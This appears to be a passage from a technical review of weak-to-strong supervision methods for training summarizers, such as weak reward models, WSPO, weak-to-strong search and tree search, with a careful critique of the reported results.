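The 2020 reward models were trained on human labels and were as large as the summarizers they were used to train. With a smaller or less accurate reward model, the summaries would probably start to get worse with less optimization, but the PPO experiment did not test this because it varied only the strength of optimization.

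### A weak supervisor scoring a larger student

Afzali and colleagues ran the online loop with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student. The weak supervisor was a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on human comparisons in the offline dataset. They weighted all pairs equally in one run (online WS-DPO) and by the supervisor's confidence in another (online CW-DPO). For comparison, they trained the same student with a ready-made external reward model released with an open-source training library. The table shows gold reward accuracy (GRA).

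| Source of the online labels | TL;DR | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor, equal weights | 44.1 | 56.3 |
| Weak supervisor, confidence weights | 46.2 | 55.1 |
| External reward model | 66.9 | 85.3 |

On TL;DR, both students trained with a weak supervisor lost to their own baseline more often than they won, so training seems to have made their summaries worse. If the test set had about 500 posts, chance in which posts were sampled is very unlikely to explain the result for equal weights, but could explain the one for confidence weights. On dialogue, both students improved a little.

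Confidence weights made no clear difference, with a gain of 2.1 points on TL;DR and a loss of 1.2 on dialogue. This online comparison isolates the effect of the weights better than the offline one, because both online versions appear to use the same kind of supervisor.

#### How much worse than offline training?

The offline CW-DPO student's GRA on TL;DR is 62.7 in the paper's main results but 56.6 in the table that compares online and offline training. The dialogue figures also conflict (73.3 and 61.3). Both of the lower figures match those of OPT-13B in the main results, which suggests that someone copied the wrong row.

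Switching the student from offline to online training lowered its TL;DR score by 16.5 points if the main results are right, or by 10.4 points if the other figure is right.

#### Why the external model did better

The external reward model also has 0.5 billion parameters and comes from Qwen2, the generation before Qwen2.5. A small model can therefore supervise this student online, so the weak supervisor's size alone does not explain its failure.

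Training data is a more likely explanation, but Afzali and colleagues do not name the data used to train the external model. If that model was trained on a wide range of model-written answers, the student's summaries would have been more like its training data. It may also have been trained on many more labels than the weak supervisor, which would make this a comparison between large and small amounts of supervision. Its preferences may also be closer to the gold reward model's. The 66.9 result shows that the online loop can work, but not that it can work with a modest set of human labels.

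The paper attributes the failure to distribution shift, meaning that the supervisor has to score texts unlike those it was trained on. To support this, the researchers converted the texts to numerical representations with BERT, an older language model, and plotted them in two dimensions. The student's responses fell in a different region from both the chosen and the rejected responses in the offline data. The plot shows that the texts differ, but not that the supervisor scores them inaccurately. The external reward model also scored new texts from the same student, without the same failure.

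On TL;DR, the student's outputs may differ from the summaries in the 2020 comparisons. They could be much longer, or they could repeat the instructions instead of summarizing, as SFT baselines in this paper sometimes do. A supervisor that was not trained on such outputs could mistakenly score them highly, and the student would then produce more of them.

A direct test would compare the supervisor's choices with human choices on pairs that the student writes at the start of training and again later. Poor agreement from the start would mean the supervisor cannot rank such close pairs at all, while good agreement that later declines would suggest drift. The paper doesn't report this comparison and gives only a final score for each run. The student may have improved at first and then declined, as the 2020 summarizers did under heavier optimization. If so, stopping earlier or using a larger $\beta$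 would have helped.

### A labeler the same size as the student

An older experiment on TL;DR had a better result with a labeler no larger than the student. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a prompted language model replaces human labelers. It compares existing summaries, a reward model learns from its choices, and the student then trains against that reward model with reinforcement learning. The labeler was much larger than the student in the main experiments, but in the "same-size" run it was the smallest PaLM 2 model, the same size as the student.

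Human evaluators compared the trained students' summaries with those of the SFT baseline:

| Source of the reward | Win rate against the SFT baseline |
|---|---|
| Human labels | 73% |
| Large labeler | 71% |
| Same-size labeler | 68% |
| Labeler scoring summaries directly | 74% |

Using the same-size labeler instead of the large one lowered the result by only 3 points. Yet the smallest PaLM 2 model agreed with human preferences only slightly more often than the weak Qwen supervisor did (62.7% against 60.7%), although the two papers may have used different test pairs. Low accuracy on existing pairs therefore does not by itself explain why the Qwen supervisor failed online.

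The last row comes from direct RLAIF, in which the labeler itself scores each new summary during training. This removes the separate reward model, which learns from a fixed set of summaries and can go out of date as the student changes. Evaluators preferred this student's summaries to the same-size student's 60% of the time, which fits the idea that a reward model trained on old summaries becomes less reliable. But direct RLAIF also changes other things, such as how the labeler expresses its judgment, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of an outdated reward model.

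Students trained on AI feedback and students trained on human feedback both tended to write longer summaries than the SFT baseline, and the extra length may have influenced the evaluators. In the main experiments, both groups still beat the baseline after the researchers adjusted for length.

In these 2023 results, the labeler was the same size as the model being trained, so they don't test weak-to-strong training. They also depend on a labeler that could follow written instructions about what makes a summary good. A 125-million-parameter model like those in the offline studies would probably need training on human comparisons before it could label summaries.

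### Training a strong reward model on weak labels

Another option is to train a large reward model on the weak supervisor's labels for existing pairs, then use its scores to train the summarizer. If training on the weak labels elicits the large model's existing ability to recognize good summaries, it could judge new ones better than the weak supervisor can.

#### Early results on ChatGPT data

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* tested the first step of this approach, reward modeling, on the private comparison data used to train ChatGPT's reward models. Performance gap recovered (PGR) was usually only about 0.1 and almost never exceeded 0.2, even when supervisor and student were fairly close in size.

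The researchers suspected that pretrained models do not readily represent the task of comparing two answers, so they first fine-tuned the student to generate the dataset's conversations, both good and bad, without the human ratings. This raised PGR by roughly 0.1 to 0.2. Passing the labels through a series of medium-sized models did not help with reward modeling, though it helped with chess puzzles.

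The student models also began to copy the supervisor's errors before finishing one pass through the data. Stopping training at the best point improved accuracy considerably, but finding that point required true labels. These results come from 2023 experiments with models from the GPT-4 family.

#### Testing on unfamiliar preference data

A reward model used online also has to work on texts that differ from its training pairs. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, from May 2026, tests this by training reward models on one dataset and evaluating them on others. It uses six datasets, none of them for summarization. The helpfulness datasets are the helpful half of HH-RLHF (Anthropic Helpful), HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback. The harmlessness datasets are the harmless half of HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL.

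The weak supervisor learns from true labels on half of one dataset, then labels the other half. The student learns from the supervisor's probabilities, used as soft labels. The model pairs are Llama 1B and 8B, and Qwen3 1.7B and 8B.

The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the Llama student was than its supervisor on the helpfulness datasets. In each cell, the first number is for ordinary training on weak labels and the second is for ANCHOR, the paper's proposed remedy.

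| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 1.7 / 3.6 | 1.5 / 8.2 | 4.8 / 7.9 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 4.6 / 2.1 | 3.1 / 3.4 | 5.0 / 5.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 5.8 / 6.0 | 0.6 / 4.4 | 1.7 / 2.3 |

Gains on familiar data did not reliably carry over to other datasets. On harmlessness, a Llama student that beat its supervisor by 3.1 points on Anthropic's data had no lead on RAIL. A Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 3.1 points below its supervisor on HelpSteer3 and roughly matched it on the other two datasets.

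Still, the paper's figures are more encouraging than its title. With ordinary training, the strong reward model trained on weak labels was better than its weak supervisor at judging unfamiliar answers in 22 of 24 combinations of models and datasets, tied in one and trailed by 0.04 points in the other.

The students trailed strong models trained on true labels by an average of 1.0 point on familiar data and 6.4 points on unfamiliar data. The paper attributes only 1.15 of those 6.4 points to weak supervision. The rest remained even when the student learned from the true labels of its own training dataset, so it comes from the move to new data.

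The Llama students' PGR on familiar data ranged from 0.32 to 1.46, far above the 0.1 in the ChatGPT experiments. One reason may be that they had less to recover. The reported gains and PGRs imply that strong Llama models trained on true labels beat the weak supervisors by only about 2 to 5 points. With such small gaps, PGR is unstable, and one Qwen student had a PGR above 15.

#### Anchoring the reward model

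ANCHOR rests on the idea that training on one dataset can overwrite general knowledge that the large model needs elsewhere. It keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model and penalizes the student for moving its internal representations away from that copy. For each answer, the penalty is

$$\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{dT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\lVert h_t-h_t^{\text{pretrained}}\big\rVert^2$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $h_t$ is the list of $d$ numbers with which the model's last layer represents token $t$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty resembles the KL term for a summarizer, except that it limits changes in a judge's representations instead of a writer's probabilities.

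On average, ANCHOR raised accuracy on unfamiliar data by about one point over ordinary training. Some gains were much larger, such as the increase from 1.5 to 8.2 in the table, but transfer from Anthropic Helpful to HelpSteer3 got worse. The Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 2.6 points below its supervisor on Anthropic Helpful, and changing the penalty strength or the layer did not fix this.

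Penalizing changes in the model's parameters instead also helped. With the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3, this method gained more than ANCHOR on UltraFeedback (9.0 points against 7.9) but much less on Anthropic Helpful (4.2 against 8.2). ANCHOR worked best at the smallest of the three penalty strengths tested, 0.0001, so an even weaker penalty might work better. ANCHOR added about 14% to training time in one representative run.

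The researchers also used their reward models to pick the best of four answers, and ANCHOR improved the choices on both familiar and unfamiliar data. They did not use the reward models in an online loop, where a student model would have many more chances to find a flaw in them.

#### Shift from and to summaries

The 2020 project offers some evidence on summaries, although its reward models learned from human labels. Stiennon and colleagues trained them only on Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles. The 1.3-billion-parameter model agreed with labelers 62.4% of the time and the 6.7-billion-parameter model 66.5%, while labelers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. The larger model's near-human agreement on new material supports using a large reward model. However, judging news summaries by ordinary models is an easier test than judging summaries by a student trained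 against the reward model.

Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, tested a shift in the other direction. They trained 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen models on OpenAI's summary comparisons, then had them label pairs of chatbot replies from a dataset about sounding human. A 7-billion-parameter student learned from those labels with offline DPO. The student neither trained on summaries nor had to write any in the test.

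GPT-4o judged which replies sounded more human, comparing each model's output after DPO with output from before it:

| Model and labels | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Weak model | 57.5% |
| Student, one weak supervisor | 67.9% |
| Student, average of three supervisors | 68.1% |
| Student, RAVEN | 70.4% |
| Student, true labels | 83.0% |

RAVEN, the paper's method, combines three supervisors that differ only in their random starting points. The student trains first on pairs where all three agree. After that, updates to the student alternate with updates to the weight each supervisor receives, so the more useful supervisors can gain influence. If $p$ is the probability that the combined supervisors assign to the preferred reply, the loss is

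$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(p\,\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y^+\mid x)}-(1-p)\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

For an undecided pair, with $p=0.5$, this is ordinary DPO with $\beta=0.5$. For a confident pair, training mostly raises the probability of the preferred reply, and the rejected one has little effect. CW-DPO, by contrast, gives almost no weight to undecided pairs.

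The student recovered 41% of the performance gap with one supervisor and 50% with RAVEN, by the paper's calculation. These percentages are hard to interpret if GPT-4o compared each model with its own starting point, because the weak model and the student would have been measured against different models. The 15-point gap between the students trained with one weak supervisor and with true labels is easier to interpret, because both started from the same model. Labels from supervisors trained on summaries were useful for chat but much worse than true labels.

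In the same paper, supervisors trained on helpfulness data labeled pairs about harmlessness. With one of these supervisors, the student's win rate was 61.4%, compared with 61.5% when the supervisor had trained on harmlessness data. But the student with the helpfulness-trained supervisor learned from three times as many pairs, which may have made up for worse labels.

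## Transferring a weak model's reward through its change in probabilities

A weak supervisor can also transfer what it learned from preference training without labeling pairs or scoring each summary separately. Preference training makes some texts more probable and others less probable for the small supervisor. Researchers can train a large model to reproduce this shift, or use the shift to steer the large model as it writes, without changing its parameters. The steering experiments on Reddit posts also include a score for the supervisor's own summaries, which the preference-label studies lack.

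### Applying one model's change to another

Tao and Li labeled pairs with the small model's implicit reward, $\beta\log\big(\pi_{\text{after}}(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{before}}(y\mid x)\big)$, where the subscripts refer to preference training. Here the same quantity becomes the reward in the reinforcement learning objective for the large model. If the KL penalty in that objective has weight $\lambda$, the exact solution is

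$$\pi_{\text{target}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{large}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\gamma},\qquad \gamma=\frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

Suppose preference training made the small model three times as likely to write summary A and left its probability for summary B unchanged. With $\gamma=1$, the target triples the large model's odds of writing A over B. With $\gamma=0.5$ it multiplies them by 9, and with $\gamma=0.1$ by about 59,000.

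Because this method uses only the change in the small model's probabilities, the small model's clumsy writing need not carry over. But the change provides no signal about distinctions the small model never learned, and the probability ratio for a summary unlike anything in its training is an extrapolation.

Ding, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *W2S-AlignTree* that the small model's reward ranks texts in the same order as the large model's would. But they assume that the small model's probabilities, before and after training, are proportional to a fixed power of the large model's. Two such models would already agree on which of any two summaries is more probable, so the assumption removes most of what makes the small model weak. Experiments are needed to determine whether the transfer works for real models.

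### Training the large model to make the same change

Zhu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, train the large model toward this target with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WSPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\left(\gamma\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{large}}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y\mid x)}\right)^2\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{large}}$ is its starting point and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the text. The loss reaches zero when the large model's log-probability for each text has changed by $1/\gamma$ times as much as the small model's.

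The method, WSPO, needs single texts instead of pairs, and the texts need not be good. It trains the large model to make a text more or less likely depending on how the small model's probability for that text changed. In a chat experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate rose from 34.4% to 45.2% with training on preferred answers, and to 40.3% with training on the rejected answers.

The loss leaves out the constant that makes the target probabilities sum to one. This constant need not be close to 1, although Zhu and colleagues argue that it stays close because the trained model must be a valid probability distribution. Suppose only two summaries are possible and the large model gives each a probability of 0.5. If the small model's ratios are 3 and 0.5, then with $\gamma=1$ the target probabilities are 1.5 and 0.25, which no model can match. The exact solution gives the first summary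 a probability of 0.86, but minimizing the loss over both summaries gives about 0.79. In practice, a model can meet more of its targets by taking probability away from texts outside the training set, so the size of this error is hard to predict.

#### A length rule on news summaries

The paper's only test on summaries uses XSum, a collection of news articles with one-sentence summaries. It had three steps:

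1. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2-1.5B on about 200,000 articles and their summaries.
2. They trained it further with PPO on about 10,000 other articles. The reward was 0 for a summary of 20 to 30 tokens and −1 for any other length.
3. They trained Qwen2-7B with WSPO to reproduce the small model's total change since pretraining, with $\gamma=0.5$.

The large model stayed within the length range about as well as a Qwen2-7B model trained directly with PPO, and did better at low sampling temperatures. Supervision from a 0.5-billion-parameter model also worked.

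This shows that a rule can pass from a small model to a large one through probabilities alone, but not that the large model wrote better summaries, because the reward depends only on length. In one printed example, the article reports that four police officers were injured and that two teenagers later faced charges of vehicle theft. The WSPO model's summary mentions a police chase in County Down and a burning car, neither of which appears in the printed article, yet it earns the full reward because it is 21 tokens long. Another summary that earns the full reward calls the footballer Neymar "Neymalink".

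The large model's summaries had a different spread of lengths from the small model's. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that the large model was not merely imitating the small one. But the reward treats all lengths from 20 to 30 alike, so a different spread within that range is not an improvement.

#### Evidence from chat

The paper's chat experiments do test quality. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 prompts, DPO raised the win rate of Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct from 2.4% to 4.0%. Transferring the smaller model's change in probabilities to Qwen2-7B-Instruct raised its win rate from 39.7% to 49.6%, while training the larger model directly with DPO left it at 39.3%.

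Zhu and colleagues describe this as the large model amplifying the small model's alignment, and say they cannot explain it. Part of the explanation is the setting $\gamma=0.1$, which sets the target at ten times the small model's change. They also applied the method to a single 7-billion-parameter model, using its own change during DPO as the signal. DPO had raised its win rate from 4.7% to 11.2%. Reproducing that change with $\gamma=1$ gave 10.9%, and exaggerating it with $\gamma=0.1$ gave 15.3%, so a stronger setting helps even without a second model. The setting does not explain the whole effect, because the 1.5-billion-parameter supervisor's signal brought the same large model to 27.7% under the same judge.

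Training a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs took 54 minutes with WSPO, compared with 95 to 120 hours with PPO. Nobody has yet reported using WSPO to transfer human preferences about summaries.

### Steering the large model as it writes

A reward for a finished summary gives no guidance halfway through. The log-ratio does, because it is a sum over tokens and has a value at every point. To see what a partial sum means, take a beginning $y'$ and add up the exact solution for the small model over every summary that starts with it:

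$$\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y'\mid x)}=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{before}}}\Big[e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\Big|\;y\text{ starts with }y'\Big]$$

The beginning of a summary gets a high ratio if the small model, before preference training, would tend to complete it well. The large model may complete it differently, so the ratio only estimates how good the finished summary will be.

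Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, use these partial scores in a procedure called chunk-level beam search. It has three settings: the number of partial summaries to keep ($W$), the number of continuations to try for each ($K$), and the number of tokens in a continuation ($L$). Starting from $W$ empty summaries, the search repeats three steps:

1. The large model writes $K$ continuations of each partial summary.
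2. The small model, before and after preference training, gives each of the $WK$ extended texts a log-ratio.
3. The search keeps the $W$ texts with the highest log-ratios and discards the rest.

When all the texts it has kept are complete, it returns the one with the highest log-ratio.

Here is an invented example for the post about wedding dresses, with $W=K=2$ and two chunks of about six words:

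| Round | Text so far | Log-ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I'm going dress shopping with | 1.2 | kept |
| 1 | My mother left when I | 0.9 | kept |
| 1 | Wedding planning is hard and | 0.1 | discarded |
| 1 | I don't know what to | −0.8 | discarded |
| 2 | I'm going dress shopping with my future mother-in-law and may cry | 2.3 | kept |
| 2 | I'm going dress shopping with my fiancé's mother on Friday | 1.0 | discarded |
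| 2 | My mother left when I was 14, so dress shopping scares me | 2.8 | returned |
| 2 | My mother left when I was 14 and I miss her | 0.6 | discarded |

The winner grew from the second-best beginning. A search that kept only one text per round would have lost it.

The large model writes every word, which keeps the result fairly close to its normal writing. Best-of-N selection is the special case in which $W=1$ and a single chunk covers the whole summary, so the small model has no influence until the summaries are finished.

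Emulated fine-tuning, an older method, adjusts the large model's probability for every token:

$$\log\pi_{\text{EFT}}(y_t)=\log\pi_{\text{large}}(y_t)+\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log\pi_{\text{after}}(y_t)-\log\pi_{\text{before}}(y_t)\Big)+\text{constant}$$

where each probability also depends on the post and the preceding tokens. This applies the earlier target formula one token at a time. It works only when both models divide text into the same tokens. Chunk-level search has no such restriction, because the small model only has to read what the large one has written.

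### Beam search on Reddit posts

Zhou and colleagues tested the search on Reddit posts, with GPT-2 (124 million parameters) as the weak supervisor. They first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the 2020 human comparisons to build a gold reward model, then used it to relabel the pairs. They trained GPT-2 on the relabeled pairs, first with supervised fine-tuning on both summaries in each pair and then with DPO. The large models were only pretrained, and their prompts included two example summaries.

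The table shows average gold rewards over three runs. The large model writes 16 texts in parallel in both best-of-16 and the search. The search used $W=K=4$ and $L=5$.

| Large model | Unsteered | Best-of-16 | Chunk-level search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large (774 million) | −1.70 | −0.76 | 0.27 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | −0.87 | −0.22 | 0.63 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.65 | 1.08 | 1.61 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.14 | 1.46 | 2.01 |

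The search improved all four models, and best-of-16 achieved between a third and a half of that gain. Feedback during writing therefore adds considerably to what feedback at the end achieves. The gain was smaller for better large models, falling from 1.97 for GPT-2 Large to 0.87 for Llama-3-8B. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a gain of 0.87 means that the gold reward model would favor the steered summary about 70% of the time.

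The paper gives the other two comparisons only in a chart. It describes the search as far better than emulated fine-tuning on summaries and nearly as good as direct tuning, in which the large model goes through the same two training stages as GPT-2. Emulated fine-tuning was possible only with the two larger GPT-2 models. The researchers tried five strength settings for emulated fine-tuning and reported the best result, but used one fixed configuration for the search, so extra tuning does not explain the search's lead.

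More searching did not always help. When the search kept only one partial summary, raising the number of continuations from 8 to 16 lowered the gold reward for all four large models. For Llama-3-8B, it fell from 1.95 to 1.68. Choosing the best of 16 continuations moves the output by a KL divergence of at most about 1.8. Best-of-16 makes this choice once per summary, while a search with five-token chunks makes it ten times for a 50-token summary, for a total of up to about 18. The search can therefore push the output much further toward whatever GPT-2 overrates. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a search with only one partial summary can commit too early to a promising start, which is another reason to keep several. Both effects may contribute to the drop.

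In one printed example, a 23-year-old woman writes that she asked her boyfriend of nine months to be exclusive, and he agreed after she threatened to leave. The tuned GPT-2's summary gets this backwards, saying that the boyfriend "insists on exclusivity", and receives −1.05 from the gold reward model. Llama-3-8B's summary scores 2.27 unsteered and 2.88 with GPT-2's guidance. The steered summary correctly says that the woman wanted exclusivity, although it implies that she is still waiting for it. GPT-2 could thus help select a summary that was more accurate than its own. The gold reward model is also imperfect, since it gave its highest score for this post, 3.04, to a steered GPT-2 XL summary that calls the boyfriend "very talented", a detail that is not in the post.

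### Tree search and the supervisor's own score

W2S-AlignTree, from Ding and colleagues, keeps every partial summary in a tree and can go back to an earlier one, whereas chunk-level beam search never returns to a text it has discarded. In each round, W2S-AlignTree chooses a partial summary, has the large model write several continuations, and scores them with the small model's log-ratio. It then passes the best score back up the tree to the earlier partial summaries that led to that continuation.

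To decide where to continue, the search follows the branch with the highest value of

$$R+c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{parent}}}}{1+N}\,(1+wH)$$

$R$ is the best log-ratio found along the branch, and the rest is a bonus for exploring. The bonus is larger for text to which the large model assigns high probability ($P$), for branches with few earlier visits ($N$), and at points where the large model spreads its probability over many continuations ($H$, the entropy of its predictions). The constants $c$ and $w$ set the strength of these effects. After the last round, the search returns the finished summary with the highest log-ratio.

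GPT-2 again served as the weak supervisor on Reddit posts. Its own summaries had an average gold reward of −0.25 before DPO and 0.12 after. The large models scored as follows:

| Large model | Unsteered | Best-of-16 | Beam search | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | −0.60 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| GPT-2 XL | −0.08 | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.73 | 1.60 | 1.66 | 2.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.56 | 1.95 | 2.08 | 2.02 |
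| Llama-2-7B | 1.20 | 1.86 | 1.83 | 2.00 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 2.14 | 1.81 | 1.33 | 2.78 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.57 | 1.43 | 1.89 | 2.19 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1.39 | 2.26 | 2.42 | 2.46 |

These scores are not comparable with those of Zhou and colleagues, because each team trained its own gold reward model and used different prompts.

The paper's abstract says the method raises Llama-3-8B's score from 1.89 to 2.19, an improvement of 15.9%. The 1.89 is the score for chunk-level beam search, which also uses GPT-2's guidance. Without guidance, Llama-3-8B scored 1.57, so weak supervision added 0.62. The 0.30 difference between the two searches measures the benefit of a better search algorithm, though some of it may come from tuning, since Ding and colleagues chose the best of several settings for their method and used only one for beam search. The percentage means little because only differences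 between reward scores are meaningful.

Tree search improved all eight models, by 0.73 on average. Of the simpler methods, best-of-16 scored below the unsteered model in three cases and beam search in two. If GPT-2's ranking were even slightly better than chance on a model's summaries, picking the top-ranked of 16 should raise the average. Either GPT-2 ranked these three models' summaries badly, or the unsteered summaries had some other advantage. The paper gives the same sampling temperature for all methods, but one of its chat tables labels the unsteered row "Greedy", meaning the model always picks the most probable token. Greedy decoding often gives better summaries than sampling, so a greedy baseline would be harder to beat.

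The design of the search also matters a lot. In one test using the same GPT-2 signal, Llama-3-8B scored 1.40 with a basic tree search, which was below its unsteered score, and 2.18 with the full version.

### The large model's head start

After tree search guided by GPT-2, Llama-3-8B's summaries score 2.19, compared with 0.12 for the tuned GPT-2's own summaries. Llama-3-8B was already 1.45 points ahead without guidance, so the guidance accounts for 0.62 points of the 2.07-point lead, or 30%.

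Performance gap recovered (PGR) would hide this distinction. If $D$ is the score of a Llama-3-8B model tuned directly on the gold labels, then

$$\text{PGR}_{\text{steered}}=\frac{2.19-0.12}{D-0.12},\qquad \text{PGR}_{\text{unsteered}}=\frac{1.57-0.12}{D-0.12}$$

If $D$ were 2.5, for example, the steered model would have a PGR of 0.87, but the same model without any supervision would already have 0.61. A more informative measure takes the unsteered model as its starting point:

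$$\frac{\text{steered}-\text{unsteered}}{\text{directly tuned}-\text{unsteered}}$$

With the same invented $D$, this comes to 0.67.

Neither measure can be calculated for the summaries, because Ding and colleagues do not give $D$. The scores in their comparison of tree search with direct DPO training match their results for writing positive movie reviews. In that comparison, GPT-2 scored 4.09, steered Llama-3-8B scored 4.78 and directly tuned Llama-3-8B scored 4.82, for a PGR of 0.95. Across the five models, PGR ranges from 0.53 to 1.21. These figures are not inflated by models that were already better than GPT-2, since every model scored below it before steering. But making a review sound positive is much easier than summarizing a post.

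The two larger GPT-2 models provide the best evidence on summaries. Both scored below the supervisor's 0.12 without steering and reached 0.41 and 0.84 with tree search. GPT-2 Large also started below the supervisor in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. In these cases, the large model could not have beaten its supervisor through its unsteered ability alone.

The steered models still had another advantage, because they generated many candidate texts for each post and kept the best, while the supervisor's score appears to come from ordinary generation. GPT-2 might also write better summaries if it searched its own drafts with the same log-ratio. Neither paper reports this test on summaries. It would show how much of the improvement requires a larger model and how much comes from searching.

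### A gold reward model that also supplied the labels

In both sets of Reddit experiments, the reward model that scored the summaries also created the preference labels GPT-2 learned from, sampling them from the Bradley-Terry probabilities given by its scores. The experiments therefore measure how well GPT-2 can pass on the preferences of that one reward model.

This is a reasonable way to study transfer because the researchers know exactly which preferences the large model should follow and can measure the result without disagreements between human labelers. The gap between a small model and the source of its labels also resembles the gap between a weak supervisor and the people who trained it.

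This result is weaker evidence that people would prefer the steered summaries, because the gold reward models matched human choices on only 73.6% of validation pairs for Zhou and colleagues and 72% for Ding and colleagues. Ding and colleagues present relabeling as a way to make the evaluation more accurate, given this imperfect score. Relabeling makes GPT-2's training data agree with the evaluator, but it doesn't bring the data or the evaluator closer to human judgment.

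The gold reward model may also favor longer summaries, and neither paper corrects its Reddit scores for length. In the example about the boyfriend, steering lengthened Llama-2-7B's summary from 31 words to 73 and raised its score from 1.98 to 2.80. Llama-3-8B's score rose by 0.61 while its summary stayed at 44 words, so length cannot explain every gain.

In a chat experiment, Zhou and colleagues used two existing pairs of 7-billion-parameter models for guidance, had GPT-4 Turbo judge the answers, and corrected the win rates for length. Guidance from Zephyr, whose own win rate was 13.2%, raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's win rate from 34.4% to 37.9%. Steering can therefore help a much stronger model without just making its answers longer, though the gain was modest. The same check on Reddit summaries would require human readers or a reward model that had no part in labeling GPT-2's training data.

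## Training on summaries or principles written by a weak model

A weak supervisor can also write text for the strong student to learn from. A student trained on the supervisor's summaries learns to reproduce them, including their flaws, unless the bad ones are filtered out. The supervisor can instead write only general principles for a good summary, which leaves the student to write every summary itself.

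### What imitation teaches

If a weak model summarizes the wedding-dress post as "I have doubts about trying on dresses", supervised fine-tuning makes each of those words more probable, including "doubts", which the post doesn't support. It also makes the end-of-summary marker more probable after "dresses", so the student learns to stop without mentioning the mother or the future mother-in-law.

Averaged over many of the weak model's summaries of a post, the loss is

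$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{weak}}}\big[-\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]=H(\pi_{\text{weak}})+\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{weak}}\,\|\,\pi\big)$$

The entropy $H$ depends only on the weak model, so training can reduce only the KL divergence, which reaches zero when the student matches the weak model exactly. No term in the loss measures quality. *Foundations of Large Language Models* also describes a version with a knowledge-distillation loss, which has the same minimum but trains the student on the weak model's probabilities for all possible next tokens instead of on finished texts. The textbook warns that a strong model fine-tuned on a weak one's predictions still cannot solve hard problems that the weak model gets wrong.

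The student can still be more accurate than the weak model if the weak model's mistakes are random. If a shopping trip is on Friday, for example, the weak model might give the correct day in 70% of its summaries and another day in the rest. A student that matches it perfectly is also wrong 30% of the time when it samples its words, but it writes "Friday" every time if it always picks the most probable word. The weak model could do the same, so a fair comparison would have both models choose their words the same way.

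A preference label, by contrast, can favor a summary that is better than any the labeler could write. But a label provides at most one bit of information about a pair of summaries, while a written summary gives the student dozens of words to learn from.

### How closely a student copies

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, show how much of a writer's style a model picks up through imitation. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on summaries that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote of news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset. The writer was much larger than the student, so this was not weak-to-strong training.

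With GPT-5-nano as the judge, the student's summaries beat the human-written references 83.37% of the time, compared with 54.90% for a student fine-tuned on those references. The larger model's summaries won 96.5% of 200 similar comparisons, so the student probably remained worse than the model it imitated.

A student trained on the larger model's text also copied its stock phrases. About 10% of the student's summaries followed a template that opens with "The article discusses" and goes on to what the author argues or advises. The larger model used this template in 10.5% of its summaries, while people used it in about 0.2% of theirs. The formula above predicts this copying, since the loss is lowest when the student uses each phrase as often as the writer of its training text does.

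The student trained on synthetic data also produced less varied summaries. Sixteen summaries of the same article scored 0.07 on a measure of differences in meaning, compared with 0.30 for the student trained on human references. The judge's win rates did not reflect this loss of variety. A tenth of the synthetic data was enough for a win rate of 83.68%, so a student can learn to imitate a writer from relatively few examples, and would learn a weak writer's mistakes too.

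### Human judgments and human summaries

The main historical evidence for learning from judgments instead of references comes from Stiennon and colleagues. Labelers preferred summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model, trained with human feedback, to the Reddit users' own summaries 61% of the time. For a 13-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate those users, the figure was 43%. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, these rates imply that labelers would prefer the smaller model's summary to the larger one's about 67% of the time.

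The human-feedback models also started with supervised fine-tuning on the Reddit summaries, so human judgments added something that imitation alone did not provide, even in a model ten times as large.

However, the two kinds of data did not cost the same, because the human judgments took thousands of hours of paid work while the reference summaries already existed on Reddit. A fair test would have required paying labelers to spend a similar amount of time writing careful summaries, which the researchers considered too expensive. The result shows that careful judgments were more useful than casual summaries, but not that they would be more useful than careful summaries.

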